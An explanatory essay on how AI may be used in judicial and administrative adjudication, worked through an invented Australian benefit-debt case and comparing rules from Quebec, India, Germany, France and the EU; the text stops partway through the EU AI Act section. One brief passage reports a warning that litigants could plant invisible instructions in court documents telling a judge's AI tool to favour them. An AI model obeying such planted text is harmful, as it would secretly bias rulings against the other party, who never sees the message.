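# AI in adjudication: finding facts, applying rules and the final authority of human judges

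## How a case is decided and what AI systems do in it

Adjudication means deciding a particular person's rights or duties by applying norms to established facts. Judges do this, as do tribunal members, arbitrators and the officials who rule on pensions, visas and licences.

Courts in several countries already use AI systems in this work. *JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) compares Brazil, China and the United States. Brazil had about 83.8 million active proceedings in 2023, and the average Brazilian judge closes more than 2,000 cases a year, so courts there have built their own AI tools. Chinese courts use software that finds similar cases and drafts judgments. American courts have adopted AI more slowly, mostly through local pilots.

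People disagree about how much of the work AI should do in deciding a case, and they often have different parts of that work in mind. A single ruling can involve tasks as different as reading payslips and deciding whether to forgive a debt, so it helps to consider each part separately.

### Courts, agencies and arbitrators

A court is independent of both sides. Its judges follow formal rules of evidence and procedure, work mostly in public, and issue judgments that bind even people who never agreed to take part in the case.

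A public agency often has a stake in its own decisions, as when the office that paid a benefit also decides whether to ask for it back. In its *Statement of Principles for Administrative Adjudication* (2024), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, describes adjudication as a decision by government officials through an administrative process. Officials usually have more freedom than judges in what they may consider. An American agency can take "official notice" of a fact that nobody put in evidence and base a finding on it. According to *Administrative Adjudications and Developing a Record for the Appeal*, a party who asks in time must then get a chance to disprove that fact.

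In arbitration, the parties agree, usually in a contract, that a private arbitrator will settle their dispute and that the award will bind them. Courts then enforce the award without rehearing the case. The parties may also have some say over the norms the arbitrator applies. Linna and Linna (2025) point out in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* that international arbitrators sometimes decide by trade custom or fairness. Two companies can therefore agree to give an AI system a role in resolving their dispute, as users of the AI arbitrator at the American arbitration body AAA-ICDR do, but someone with a dispute over welfare benefits cannot choose the forum.

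### One case, step by step

The case below is invented and its payment rates are simplified, but the law is Australian social security law.

Nora Webb rents a house with Paul, her former partner. For 20 fortnights she drew a benefit at the rate for single people while working casual shifts. For the other six fortnights of that year she had a full-time job paying $2,000 a fortnight and claimed nothing. Two years later the agency writes to her. It believes she earned more than she reported and that she and Paul were a couple all along, and it wants $2,100 back.

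The decision-maker first chooses what evidence to admit. A judge might exclude a neighbour's gossip, but an agency official can consider almost anything relevant, such as payslips, bank statements, the lease and Nora's own account. The official's harder job is deciding how much weight to give each item. The Department of Social Services tells its staff, in *Determining separation under one roof*, to give more weight to independent people who have dealt with the household professionally, such as a counsellor or solicitor, than to family and friends. It also tells them not to contact the other party where there are signs of domestic violence, which justifiably keeps some evidence out of the file.

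The official then finds the primary facts, which are what happened, stated without any legal or moral label. How much Nora earned in each fortnight is a primary fact. She reported $300 for every fortnight on the benefit, but her payslips show $300 for ten of them and $400 for the other ten. The tax office has only her total for the year, $19,000. Dividing that by 26 gives about $731 a fortnight, far more than she earned in any fortnight on the benefit. An official who treated this average as her actual fortnightly earnings would get the facts wrong, even though the tax record is accurate.

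Facts are seldom certain, so the law sets a standard of proof, which is how probable a disputed fact must be before the decider may treat it as established. In civil and administrative cases, this is normally the balance of probabilities (more likely than not). A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. When there is not enough evidence to settle a fact, rules on the burden of proof determine which side loses. Judges need these rules because they must give judgment even when the matter is unclear. Linna and Linna warn that an AI system that decides on weak evidence without applying these rules bypasses a basic part of fair procedure.

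The next step is characterisation, which means deciding whether the primary facts fall under a legal category. Nobody disputes that Nora and Paul share a house and split the rent. They also still have a car loan together, and she went to his mother's for Christmas. Nora says they broke up before she claimed and that neither could afford to move out. The decision-maker must determine whether she was a "member of a couple". Under the Federal Register of Legislation's *Social Security Act 1991* (2025), the Secretary of the department, in whose name officials decide, must consider all the circumstances of the relationship, particularly money, the household, social life, any sexual relationship, and the pair's commitment to each other. The Act lists details such as who does the housework and whether the two people see their relationship as marriage-like, but it has no points system for adding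 these up.

Official guidance narrows the question only a little. In the Department of Social Services' *Types of member of a couple relationships*, the test for an unmarried pair is whether they are a couple "on a genuine domestic basis", with no minimum period for most claimants. Nora's own opinion counts, but Basic Rights Queensland's *Member of a couple for young people* (2019) warns claimants that their opinion doesn't bind Centrelink, the benefits agency. The answer matters because couples get lower payments or none. Kabare's *Entangled* (2025) describes the assumption behind this, that couples pool their money and live more cheaply. An outsider can't always tell a mistake of characterisation from a weak set of facts. The Australian Law Reform Commission records that the Commonwealth Ombudsman was uncertain which of the two explained some disputed findings about couples.

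The official also has to choose and interpret the legal rule. That means finding the version of the law in force during those 20 fortnights, working out which provision prevails where a specific one and a general one overlap, and deciding what the words mean. In Nora's case, the phrase "living separately and apart" is hard to apply because she and Paul share a home. The Department of Social Services accepts that people can live apart under one roof if the relationship has completely broken down and at least one of them has formed the intention to end it and acted on that intention. In practice, officials need to know the rule while they are still finding facts, because without knowing the five groups of circumstances they would have no reason to ask about Christmas.

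Applying the law to the earnings is arithmetic. Suppose the single rate is $800 a fortnight, the rate for a member of a couple is $720, and the payment falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. (The real test can also count a partner's income, which this example leaves out.) Nora reported earning $300 a fortnight, so she received $725 at the single rate.

| | Due in the ten $300 fortnights | Due in the ten $400 fortnights | Debt over 20 fortnights |
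|---|---|---|---|
| Nora was single | $725 | $675 | $500 |
| Nora was a member of a couple | $645 | $595 | $2,100 |

So $1,600 of the debt hangs on the characterisation and $500 on the payslips.

The 50-cent reduction is a rule, so the result is fixed once its stated conditions are met. "Member of a couple" works as a standard, like "reasonable care", and leaves the decider to weigh considerations. Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they work badly in situations their drafters didn't foresee. Standards handle unusual cases better, though two careful officials may disagree about the result. Australia's legislative drafters treat the difference as important for automation, and the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) separates decisions on objective criteria from decisions that involve judgement, such as whether a person is "fit and proper" or has made reasonable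 efforts. Lawyers call a judge a formalist if he or she decides by the stated law alone, without regard to sympathy, policy or the justice of the result, which is easier to do with rules than with standards.

Even if Nora owes the debt, she may not have to repay it. She is behind on the rent and looks after a mother with dementia, and the law allows the Secretary to waive all or part of a debt in special circumstances. The Department of Social Services' *Waiver of debt on the basis of special circumstances* sets out the conditions. Financial hardship alone isn't enough for a waiver, though in that case the agency may write the debt off temporarily. Her circumstances must set her apart from the many people who do repay. She also must not have knowingly misreported her earnings without justification. "Knowingly" requires actual knowledge, so carelessness doesn't count against her in the same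 way.

If Nora meets those conditions, the official could waive a fifth, half or all of the debt, and more than one of these choices would be lawful. Dolidze's *Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Decision-Making* (2026) defines this discretion as a legally bounded choice among permissible alternatives. Establishing more facts won't settle the choice because, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) explains, the decision maker also has to decide how much weight each circumstance deserves.

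Then the official gives reasons. Borchers, in *Making Findings of Fact and Preparing a Decision*, quotes a Californian court's view that written findings serve to "bridge the analytical gap" between the raw evidence and the final order. From the reasons, Nora can see which step went against her, and so whether she should look for old payslips or ask a counsellor for a letter.

The last stage is appeal. Another official within the agency can review the case, and Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, requires staff to consider waiving the debt both when they first raise it and on review. Nora can then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal, whose members can make the decision afresh in the agency's place (called merits review). The Federal Court can correct errors of law but doesn't normally find the facts again.

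### Five roles for an AI system

Writers usually sort AI in courts into two or three categories. *AI Systems in Judicial Decision-Making* (Strikaitė-Latušinskaja, 2025) separates systems that support a judge from systems that replace one. Dolidze distinguishes auxiliary tools, partly automated decision support and fully automated adjudication. Nora's case needs a finer division, because a program that flags her payslips and a program that writes her whole ruling both count as supporting an official.

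1. *Producing evidence.* A data-matching program compares the earnings Nora reported with her employer's records and flags a gap. A person decides what the gap proves.
2. *Assisting with the file.* The system summarises documents, builds a timeline, finds the relevant provisions or points out that two statements conflict.
3. *Drafting the ruling.* The system proposes findings, an outcome and reasons. Nothing happens to Nora until an official adopts them.
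4. *Deciding subject to human review.* The system issues the debt notice and it takes effect. A person may examine it later, for instance because Nora objects, and has the power to change it.
5. *Deciding finally.* The system's decision binds Nora, and no person has the power to change it.

Drafting and deciding can look much the same to Nora. An official who signs every draft unread has in effect handed over the decision. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. Signing drafts unread also raises the legal problem of improper delegation, which occurs when a decider lets someone or something else make a decision that the law assigns to that decider.

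Legislatures can avoid the delegation problem by authorising a machine to decide. In Britain, *Use of computers*, a section of the Social Security Act 1998, allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. Australia has a similar power in section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, according to Services Australia's *Social Security Guide*. Claimants in both countries can still appeal to a human reviewer. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel says a new Australian law of this type must identify, by position or title, a person with ultimate responsibility. The law typically treats the machine's decision as that person's own, even if they never saw it.

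Final authority is the power to make the decision that binds the parties, including the power to reject what a machine proposes. A person keeps this authority in the first four roles.

### How the systems reach an output

Rule-based software is the oldest kind. Programmers translate legal conditions into explicit instructions (if earnings exceed $150, subtract half of the excess), and the same input always gives the same output. Social Security Scotland's *Automated decision making* gives the example of the Winter Heating Payment. A computer checks the award criteria and pays automatically if the person meets them, while caseworkers handle manual applications. This software would get Nora's arithmetic right every time, but someone has to enter whether she was single, and it can take into account only what its programmers provided for. According to the International Ombudsman Institute's *AUSTRALIA*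 notice, the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in August 2025 on income support that was cancelled automatically without anyone considering the job seeker's circumstances.

To build a statistical risk score, developers collect thousands of old files with known outcomes, and a program gives each feature, such as irregular hours or a shared address, a weight based on how strongly it was associated with overpayment. A simple system multiplies each feature of a new claim by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the scores are well calibrated, about 70 in 100 claims with a score of 0.7 involved an overpayment. Nora's claim might be one of the other 30. Someone also has to choose the score at which the agency acts, and that choice depends on how bad it is to pursue the wrong person. Ferrari and colleagues add that predictive systems perform poorly in situations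 unlike those in their data.

A large language model (LLM) learns from a large amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Given Nora's file and an instruction, it calculates a probability for each possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it has produced a summary or a draft ruling. The selection usually involves some chance, so the same prompt can give different answers. The text can also contain a plausible citation to a case that doesn't exist, which is called a hallucination. Developers reduce such errors by having the system look up statutes and precedents first and work from those. Linna and Linna observe that this helps little with evidence, because statutes and precedents don't show whether a certain person was in a certain place at a certain time.

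Agencies can combine these three kinds of system. A risk score might flag Nora's claim, an LLM might read her bank statements and draft the letter, and rule-based software might calculate the sum. Only the LLM can produce an answer with written reasons at every step, including the decisions on whether she and Paul were a couple and how much of the debt to waive.

### Four views

There are four main views on how much of this AI should do. The first is that people should do every step that calls for judgement, from Nora's earnings to the waiver. The second is that machines may settle the facts and apply fixed rules, leaving people to decide only the evaluative questions, whose answers depend on a judgement of value. The third, which is more permissive, is that AI may draft the ruling, or even decide first, as long as a person makes the final decision. The most permissive view is that AI should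 decide wherever it judges better than people do, and that its decision may then be final.

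## The view that people should do all of the judging

On the strictest view, a judge may use AI to translate a document, find a passage or correct spelling, but must personally assess the evidence, characterise the facts, reason to an outcome and write the reasons. An official handling Nora's case could ask a program to find every payment marked "rent" in her bank statements, but could not ask it whether those payments mean that she and Paul are a couple.

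A few courts allow even less. When Canadian Lawyer surveyed Canada's courts, the Newfoundland and Labrador Court of Appeal said it doesn't approve of any use of generative AI (systems such as LLMs that produce new text) by judges or law clerks.

### Quebec's guidelines

Quebec's chief judges have set out this view in detail, and two incidents gave them reason to act quickly. In March, the newspaper La Presse reported that a Quebec decision cited cases that didn't exist, which suggested that the judge might have used generative AI (CFJC Today, *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning*, 2026). In April, the Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award that relied on invented authorities (law firm BLG, *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, 2026).

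On 31 August 2026, the heads of Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts signed joint guidelines for judges on using generative AI (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*). When they announced the guidelines four days later, they called judging a deeply human act that generative AI cannot perform "even in part" (Cour supérieure du Québec, *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, 2026).

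The guidelines advise judges not to use generative AI to reason about the law, analyse or characterise facts, weigh evidence and credibility, determine the outcome, or write any of the analysis in a judgment. Judges may use it to correct or translate text they have written themselves, other than a draft judgment. They may also use it to arrange facts they have already selected into a chronology, summarise testimony, or search a particular document. They have to check all of its output against the source and keep confidential material out of it.

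The chief judges call these recommendations, although some of the wording is firmer. They write that a judge "must not" use AI where doing so would have the effect of deciding the outcome, judging credibility, interpreting disputed facts or formulating the reasons.

Of the uses of AI that the guidelines permit, summarizing is the hardest to keep within bounds. AI may report who said what and in what order, but only the judge may select what is relevant, decisive or credible. Yet every summary leaves something out. Suppose Nora's landlord writes a three-page letter, and one sentence mentions that Paul kept his clothes in the spare room. If AI leaves that sentence out of a one-paragraph summary, it has treated the sentence as unimportant, when it may be the best evidence that the couple had separated. The guidelines therefore require the judge to verify the whole summary, which in practice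 means reading the letter. The chief judges accept this extra work, and warn that it can cancel out the apparent gain in efficiency.

Some of the chief judges' reasons concern the tools judges have today. These tools are opaque and hallucinate, and no Quebec court has an approved and secure one, so the chief judges promise to revisit the guidelines as things change. Other reasons would apply even to a much better tool. An AI system isn't accountable to anyone for a ruling, and the chief judges see judging as an exercise of moral responsibility. They also assert that generative AI doesn't understand law and only simulates reasoning. This claim carries less weight, because they offer no test of it, and a system might produce sound legal analysis whether or not it understands anything.

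### India's draft regulations

India's Supreme Court has proposed rules that start from a similar principle but are less strict. Its AI committee published the draft *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts, 2026* (2026) on 3 June. They would cover every court in the country and the tribunals and commissions that decide disputes. According to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026), judges had grown worried about AI tools inventing case law that influenced judgments.

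The committee extended the deadline for comments on the rules from 20 June to 15 July. The rules were apparently still a draft on 24 November, when the Hindi news outlet Jagran described them as one. Even after adoption, the Chief Justice of India and the chief justice of each High Court would choose when they take effect.

Regulation 20 of the draft forbids a court to reach an outcome by algorithm "alone" or "solely" on AI-generated material. AI may not adjudicate or sentence without a human in the loop, and the judge must treat anything it produces on those questions as advisory and evaluate the matter independently. With the right approval, then, an Indian judge could apparently ask an AI system to analyse what sentence fits a case, which a Quebec judge who follows the guidelines wouldn't do. Press coverage has made the draft sound stricter than it is. The Pioneer reported that regulation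 20 strictly forbids the use of AI to reach judgments, pass sentence or determine whether a witness is credible.

The Indian draft would bar courts from using any risk score to assess whether a defendant will flee or reoffend, whether to grant bail, or whether a witness is credible. The last item is oddly drafted, since the regulations define a risk score as an estimate of someone's future behaviour, and a witness's truthfulness usually concerns the past. The draft clearly rules out a numerical honesty score, but it's less clear whether a judge could have an LLM list the contradictions in someone's testimony and comment on them in prose.

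| | Quebec guidelines | Indian draft |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | The judge's own text, but not draft judgments | Judgments, orders and pleadings, with a human check |
| Legal research | Searching a specific document given to the tool | Research and finding precedents, with approval and supervision |
| Summaries | Descriptive only | Allowed, with approval and supervision |
| Witness credibility | Advised against | Scores banned |
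| Outcome or sentence | Advised against | Advisory output allowed, never as the sole basis |
| Writing the reasons | Advised against, in whole or in part | Not on the list of permitted uses, so needs separate written approval |

The two documents also differ on what should happen when a judge is unsure. Quebec's chief judges recommend abstaining, while the Indian draft presumes in favour of responsible adoption and requires an authority that refuses to allow a tool to give written reasons. The draft also lets the officer responsible for a tool skip verifying its output, provided the reasons are put in writing. This exception is surprising because the rules were prompted partly by invented cases.

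### Hearing the parties

The main case for the strict view is about how courts reach decisions, and it would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes. (The moral arguments, that only a person can show mercy or respect someone's dignity, are separate.)

This view starts from the old principle that whoever decides a case must hear it. If an AI system weighs a person's account and an official simply adopts its conclusion, the official has decided the case without hearing that person, and nobody else has heard them either.

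Defenders of the strict view say that hearing someone takes social skill as well as access to their words. Suppose Nora tells the official, "We were together for Christmas." The official can ask what she means by "together", notice that she has misunderstood the question, rephrase it and let her respond to what the neighbour said. A good questioner brings out facts that weren't in the file. Defenders also argue that a text that reads like a judgment doesn't prove that whatever produced it understood the witness, and that more training won't fix this because machines differ from judges in kind.

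Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argues that judging takes empathy with people's hopes and failings, and that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important". He is happy for AI to help judges find their way through the mass of documents in a complex fraud case. Scottish Legal News summarises his newspaper article in *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*.

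Impressions are unreliable, since psychologists have repeatedly found that people are only slightly better than chance at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying. The point about questioning is much stronger, but it applies only where there is a hearing. Officials decide many cases like Nora's on paper, and there the argument supports, at most, having a person read what she sent.

The principle that "the one who decides must hear" has never required the decider to do all the work. The US Supreme Court gave the principle this wording, its best known, in *Morgan v. United States* (1936). In the same judgment, the Court allowed subordinates to take, sift and analyse the evidence, so long as the official who made the decision actually considered it. A defender of the strict view that people should do all of the judging therefore has to explain why an AI system may not do the sifting.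 One possible answer is that an official can ask a subordinate what he or she left out of a summary and why. An LLM can answer the same question, but its answer may not describe how it actually produced the summary.

A fair hearing also means that parties can respond to whatever might count against them, which is the point of the American rule on official notice. For the same reason, the Cour supérieure du Québec guidelines advise judges not to use AI to obtain outside information that could affect the decision unless the parties can debate it first. It is hard to guarantee them that chance when a judge uses an LLM. Its analysis of Nora's household might rest on a generalisation about separated couples that it absorbed in training, which Nora can't dispute if nobody has told her about it.

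The guidelines also warn that documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions. A litigant could add invisible text to a contract telling the judge's AI tool to favour his side. That amounts to a message to the court that the other side never sees.

### Whether judging can be divided

The Quebec guidelines forbid judges to delegate the decision "in whole or in part". The ban on partial delegation needs a separate defence, because someone could accept that a person must decide and still delegate several of the steps to AI.

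Defenders of this view argue that the steps depend on one another, so whoever assembles the facts is already making guesses about the law. The question about Christmas came from the legal test, and Nora's answer might lead the official to recheck the bank statements for shared presents or travel.

Writing is also part of judging. Judges sometimes change their minds when they try to explain a conclusion and find that the explanation doesn't work. A judge who asks an LLM for the reasons loses that check, because the LLM can write a fluent justification for either result. The judge may also anchor on the LLM's answer, staying close to it because it was the first one they saw. An optional checklist attached to the guidelines includes a question about whether judges worked out their own analysis before consulting the tool.

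Courts routinely divide the work of judging, which would be improper if judging were indivisible. Juries convict defendants and judges sentence them. Trial judges find the facts, and appeal courts mostly accept their findings. In many courts, law clerks write first drafts of judgments.

Defenders of this view can reply that the jurors, trial judges and clerks who already share the work of judging are people with duties to the court, and can be held to account if they break them. This is a fair point about accountability, but it concedes that judging can be divided. It leaves a narrower and more plausible claim, that a judge should share the work only with someone whose contribution the judge can question and check. Whether an AI system could ever meet that condition is partly an empirical question.

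The strict view also has a practical gap, because a judge who never uses generative AI may still sign an analysis that a clerk generated with it. Only three of the courts in the Canadian Lawyer survey said they had rules on how clerks may use the technology.

### Independence from the people who build the tools

Judges are supposed to be free of pressure from governments, companies and anyone else with an interest in a case. A court that relies on an AI system depends on whoever builds, hosts and updates it.

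The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes a pilot in which 22 volunteer judges used nine AI assistants from December 2025 to March 2026. The judges used them for editing, translation, finding legal provisions and similar tasks. The court didn't authorise the assistants to draft judgments or interpret the law. Partway through the pilot, Microsoft updated the platform, the assistants began to behave differently, and the team had to retest everything before continuing.

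That update did no reported harm. But a company had changed a tool that judges were using, for reasons unrelated to the court, and a less careful team might not have noticed. The assistants also ran inside the computer system of Quebec's justice ministry, and the Quebec government is often a party in court. The court said the ministry couldn't read the judges' conversations with the assistants, but the court couldn't guarantee that all the data would stay in Canada. The court now wants its own technical staff so that it depends less on outsiders.

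Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 84% said they had kept their professional autonomy and none reported that AI had influenced a decision. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the judges were volunteers and people are often unaware of what has influenced them. The judges also used AI only for the kind of preparatory work that the strict view already allows.

The Council of Europe draws a more moderate conclusion from the same worry. Its guidelines on generative AI in courts call for tools under public control, guaranteed access to a human judge, and AI results that are never binding. Public control would help with unannounced updates. It would do less for someone like Nora, whose opponent is a public agency, unless the courts controlled the tool. Judges already depend on private companies for databases of precedents, and the ranking of search results affects which cases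 they read. The strict view is right that a supplier has more influence when its tool drafts an analysis than when it ranks a list, but a court that tests and runs its own system could remove much of that influence.

### Public confidence

Courts rely on people obeying rulings they dislike. Scottish Legal News quotes Sumption's prediction that people will less readily accept a decision against them if it seems to come from a machine. He also wants courts to be open about any use of AI, which would test his prediction.

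Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia ran two experiments for *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), asking ordinary people how fair they found legal proceedings before a human judge or an AI judge. People rated the human proceedings as fairer. The gap shrank when the AI judge gave the litigant a hearing and when people could more easily interpret its decision. In some circumstances, people thought the AI proceedings were no less fair than the human ones.

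Sumption is therefore right that people start out preferring a human judge, but the experiments suggest a different reason. The preference had more to do with beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than with doubts about whether litigants had a say or the judge understood their perspective. If so, good evidence that a system was accurate might win people over even if the system had no empathy.

This evidence is limited because the participants were judging proceedings from the outside, whereas Sumption is talking about people who have just lost. The experiments also predate ChatGPT, and opinions of AI may have changed in either direction since.

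The result about hearings poses another problem for the strict view, which implies that a hearing before a machine is empty because nobody is listening. The hearing still made the process seem fairer. An agency could presumably improve its fairness ratings by adding a hearing that had no effect on its decisions. People's confidence in a procedure matters, but it's a poor guide to whether the procedure deserves it, so the strict view has to rest mainly on the other arguments from process.

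### The cost of delay and human error

The main objection to the strict view is that people wait years for human judges, who then make mistakes. A claimant who dies before judgment hasn't had a hearing in any useful sense. India is the usual example of these delays. Chambers' *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Courts* cites more than 93,000 pending matters as of March 2026, which can be only a small fraction of the total, since India's courts as a whole have tens of millions of cases waiting.

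Defenders can reply that much of the delay comes from work other than judging. Courts lose time on scheduling, defective filings, transcripts and translations, and AI can help with all of these without judging anything. India already uses AI for some of this work. LiveLaw's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence In Indian Judiciary* reports that the Kerala High Court has required its district courts to use a tool called Adalat AI to transcribe witness testimony, and Jagran reports that another tool, SUVAS, translates judgments into more than 15 languages. Governments can also appoint more judges. Sumption expects AI to speed things up less than ministers hope.

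The strength of this reply depends on how judges spend their time. Suppose a judge spends ten hours on a typical case: four in the hearing, three on paperwork and three writing the judgment. If AI halves the paperwork, the case takes 8.5 hours and the judge can finish about 18% more cases. If AI also drafts the judgment and checking it takes one hour, the case takes 6.5 hours and the judge can finish about 54% more. Courts that follow the strict view give up the difference between those figures. If proper checking takes as long as writing the judgment, as Quebec's chief judges fear it might, the difference disappears.

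The reply is also weaker where courts are overwhelmed. The average Brazilian judge has roughly an hour of working time for each case. Many of those cases are probably routine, but some can't be getting the patient personal attention that the strict view describes. A fair comparison would be between an actual machine and a judge working under these conditions, rather than an ideal judge.

Supporters of the strict view can answer concerns about human error by arguing that judges' mistakes are easier to correct than an AI system's. Different judges make different mistakes, and an appeal court can correct them one at a time. If every judge in a country used the same AI system, one flaw could affect thousands of rulings before anyone noticed, and the appeal judges might be using that system too. This is a good reason to be careful about relying on a single tool, but it doesn't show that people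 make fewer mistakes overall. Anyone who holds the strict view on grounds of process should admit that it could mean more wrong decisions if machines turn out to be more accurate.

Nora might well prefer a machine's ruling next week to a person's ruling in three years, but under the strict view she couldn't choose it. Defenders of that view can say that the choice wouldn't be very free. She is behind on her rent and can't afford to wait, while a richer litigant could hold out for a human judge, so the machine would end up judging mainly the poor. But under the strict view she still waits three years, and the state has to decide whether to pay for enough judges to shorten the wait.

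## The view that machines may settle facts and fixed rules while people evaluate

Many people who reject the strict view still don't want a machine deciding what is fair. They would have people answer only the evaluative questions and leave the rest to machines. In Nora's case, software could work out her earnings from the payslips and apply the 50-cent reduction. An official would decide whether she and Paul were a couple and whether to waive any of the debt.

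This view rests on the idea that a fixed rule already reflects the legislature's value judgments. When a legislature sets the reduction at 50 cents for every dollar above $150, it has already weighed claimants' needs against the cost to taxpayers. An official who applies that rule adds no values of their own, and isn't allowed to. A term such as "special circumstances" leaves some of the weighing to be done in each case by someone with public authority. The view assumes that people can tell the two types of question apart, which its critics dispute.

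### Speed, equal treatment and judges' time

Karin Schwartz, a California trial judge, writes in *Beyond chatbots* (2026) that she had about 930 civil cases and a third of one research attorney's time. A federal judge may have around 350 cases and several law clerks. Two hours on each of Schwartz's cases would take 1,860 hours, more than most people work in a year. She expects the load to grow because AI makes it cheaper for lawyers and people without lawyers to produce court papers.

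In *The agentic referee* (2026), Schwartz suggests that AI could support judges with some tasks she calls "repetitive and fact-bound". One is reviewing default judgments, which courts give against defendants who never respond. The judge still has to check the plaintiff's papers, and AI could go through them with a checklist. Her other examples are reviewing proposed settlements of class actions and of PAGA claims, in which Californian employees seek penalties on the state's behalf for labour-law violations.

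The label "fact-bound" fits default judgments better than settlements. A program can check that notice of a settlement went to every worker and that the lawyers' fees add up. But the judge must also find the deal fair to workers who aren't in court, which requires evaluation.

Schwartz's limits on AI depend at least as much on what is at stake, and on whether both sides can spot a mistake, as on whether a question is evaluative. If both sides agree, she would also let an AI system propose rulings on disputes about what evidence each side must hand over, and those disputes often depend on whether a request is reasonable. She would leave the most severe sanctions to a judge and exclude cases in which one side has no lawyer.

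Equal treatment is a stronger argument for automating routine cases than difficult ones. Two claimants with the same payslips and status should owe the same amount, and if officials calculate different figures for them, at least one official is wrong. Software that applies a fixed rule prevents that mistake, but it can't prevent unfairness that comes from bad data. A program that treated Nora's yearly average as her fortnightly earnings would make the same error with every casual worker. Uniformity matters less for waivers, because two officials can lawfully reach different results. Even so, a claimant could reasonably complain if someone in nearly identical circumstances got a better deal.

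Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court of Australia makes the argument about judges' time. He is overseeing a class action for McDonald's restaurant managers who say they weren't paid for work before and after their rostered shifts. The employers' records are spread across different systems, and lawyers told him that collating such records had required "vast" expenditure in earlier cases. On 25 August 2026, in *Rogers v McDonald’s Australia Ltd (AI-use)*, he ordered the parties to confer, with help from technology experts, on whether to use AI to analyse the pay data, prepare chronologies and summarise documents. They had until 6 November to report back.

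Lee said that people must be able to trace a tool's output to the original records and correct it, but he didn't choose a tool or order anyone to use one. Two days later he made a similar order in a class action over the failed investment firm Blue Sky, *R&B Investments Pty Ltd (Trustee) v Blue Sky Alternative Investments Limited* (2026). Four of the respondents had spent a total of $8.2 million on lawyers, and none had yet filed witness or expert evidence.

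Lee wants technology to do the work that doesn't need human judgement, but he would give machines a smaller role than this view allows. In the McDonald's case he ruled out giving a machine "any substantive adjudicative task". In the Blue Sky case he added that the point is not "to allow a machine to determine what happened". A judge who followed his approach could have AI organise the evidence about Nora's earnings, but would make the finding personally.

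The McDonald's case gives him a good reason for caution. The issues for trial include factual questions, such as whether an employee began work before the rostered time, and evaluative ones, such as whether extra hours were reasonable. But the managers complain that they did work the records don't show. A program could work out exactly when a manager clocked in, but not whether she had already been working for 15 minutes. That is a factual question, but the court may have to hear witnesses to answer it.

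### Germany: does the agency have a choice?

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, comes closest to making this view law. As set out in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, it allows an agency to issue a decision entirely by automatic means if another legal provision permits the automation and the agency has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment" (*Beurteilungsspielraum*).

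A margin of assessment concerns whether a legal category fits, whereas discretion concerns the outcome. An agency has such a margin when the courts accept its judgement on this and check only for certain kinds of error. Exam marks are the usual example, because a German court won't normally mark the paper again.

The flat-rate broadcasting fee that German households pay is an easy case for automation. Under the provision *Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, published by Gesetze Bayern, regional broadcasters may issue fee notices without human involvement, but only where they have no discretion or margin of assessment.

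Section 35a applies only to agencies, not courts, and only to decisions that no person takes part in. If an official signs the decision, section 35a doesn't apply, even if a machine drafted all of it. The section also leaves many vague standards open to automation. German courts assume that most such terms have one correct answer in a given case, and they review the agency's answer in full, so the agency has no margin of assessment. Whether two people live as a couple is normally a question of this kind, so the German test doesn't clearly reserve it for a person, even though answering it takes a lot of judgement.

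German law also lets agencies skip the usual hearing before an automated decision and, in some cases, the written reasons. But the agency must consider any relevant facts someone supplies that the automatic process would miss. If Nora wrote to say that she and Paul had separated, the agency would have to consider her letter even if the form had no box for that information.

Tax and welfare decisions have their own provisions, which Birner examines together with section 35a in *Verwaltungsautomatisierung nach dem Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Besteuerungsverfahrens*. These provisions permit full automation unless there is a reason for an official to deal with the individual case. They therefore divide the work differently, by case rather than by question. A German version of Nora's case would come under the welfare provision, and her letter about the separation would be an obvious reason to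 involve an official.

### France: is a court assessing someone's behaviour?

French law has restricted automated judgments about people since 1978. Under article 47 of the current Data Protection Act, a court decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour may not be based on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality.

The ban applies only if the decision assesses behaviour and the program evaluates personality. A French court could use software to add up bank transfers in a fraud trial, but it couldn't base a conviction on the defendant's score for dishonesty. The judge couldn't avoid the ban by also considering other evidence, because the ban isn't limited to decisions based solely on the score.

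Article 47 is more permissive towards agencies. An agency may automate a decision completely if the program uses no sensitive data, such as data about someone's health or sex life. It must tell the person that it used an algorithm and be able to explain in detail how the program handled their case. It may not decide an internal appeal by automation alone. The EU's general limits on solely automated decisions also apply. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council added that an agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and approval.

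The restriction on courts doesn't match the distinction between facts and values. How likely Nora is to misreport her income is a factual question, and a risk score might estimate the probability well. French law still bars a court from using such a score as a basis for assessing her conduct. A defender of the rule could say that a court should judge Nora on what she did, not on how people like her tend to behave.

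### The EU AI Act: how much does the system influence the ruling?

The EU's AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as "high-risk". Point 8(a) of the list in Annex III covers systems intended to help courts research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. It also covers similar uses in arbitration and other alternatives to court. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage the risks, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them.

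Under article 6(3), a provider can exempt a listed system that does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories
- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
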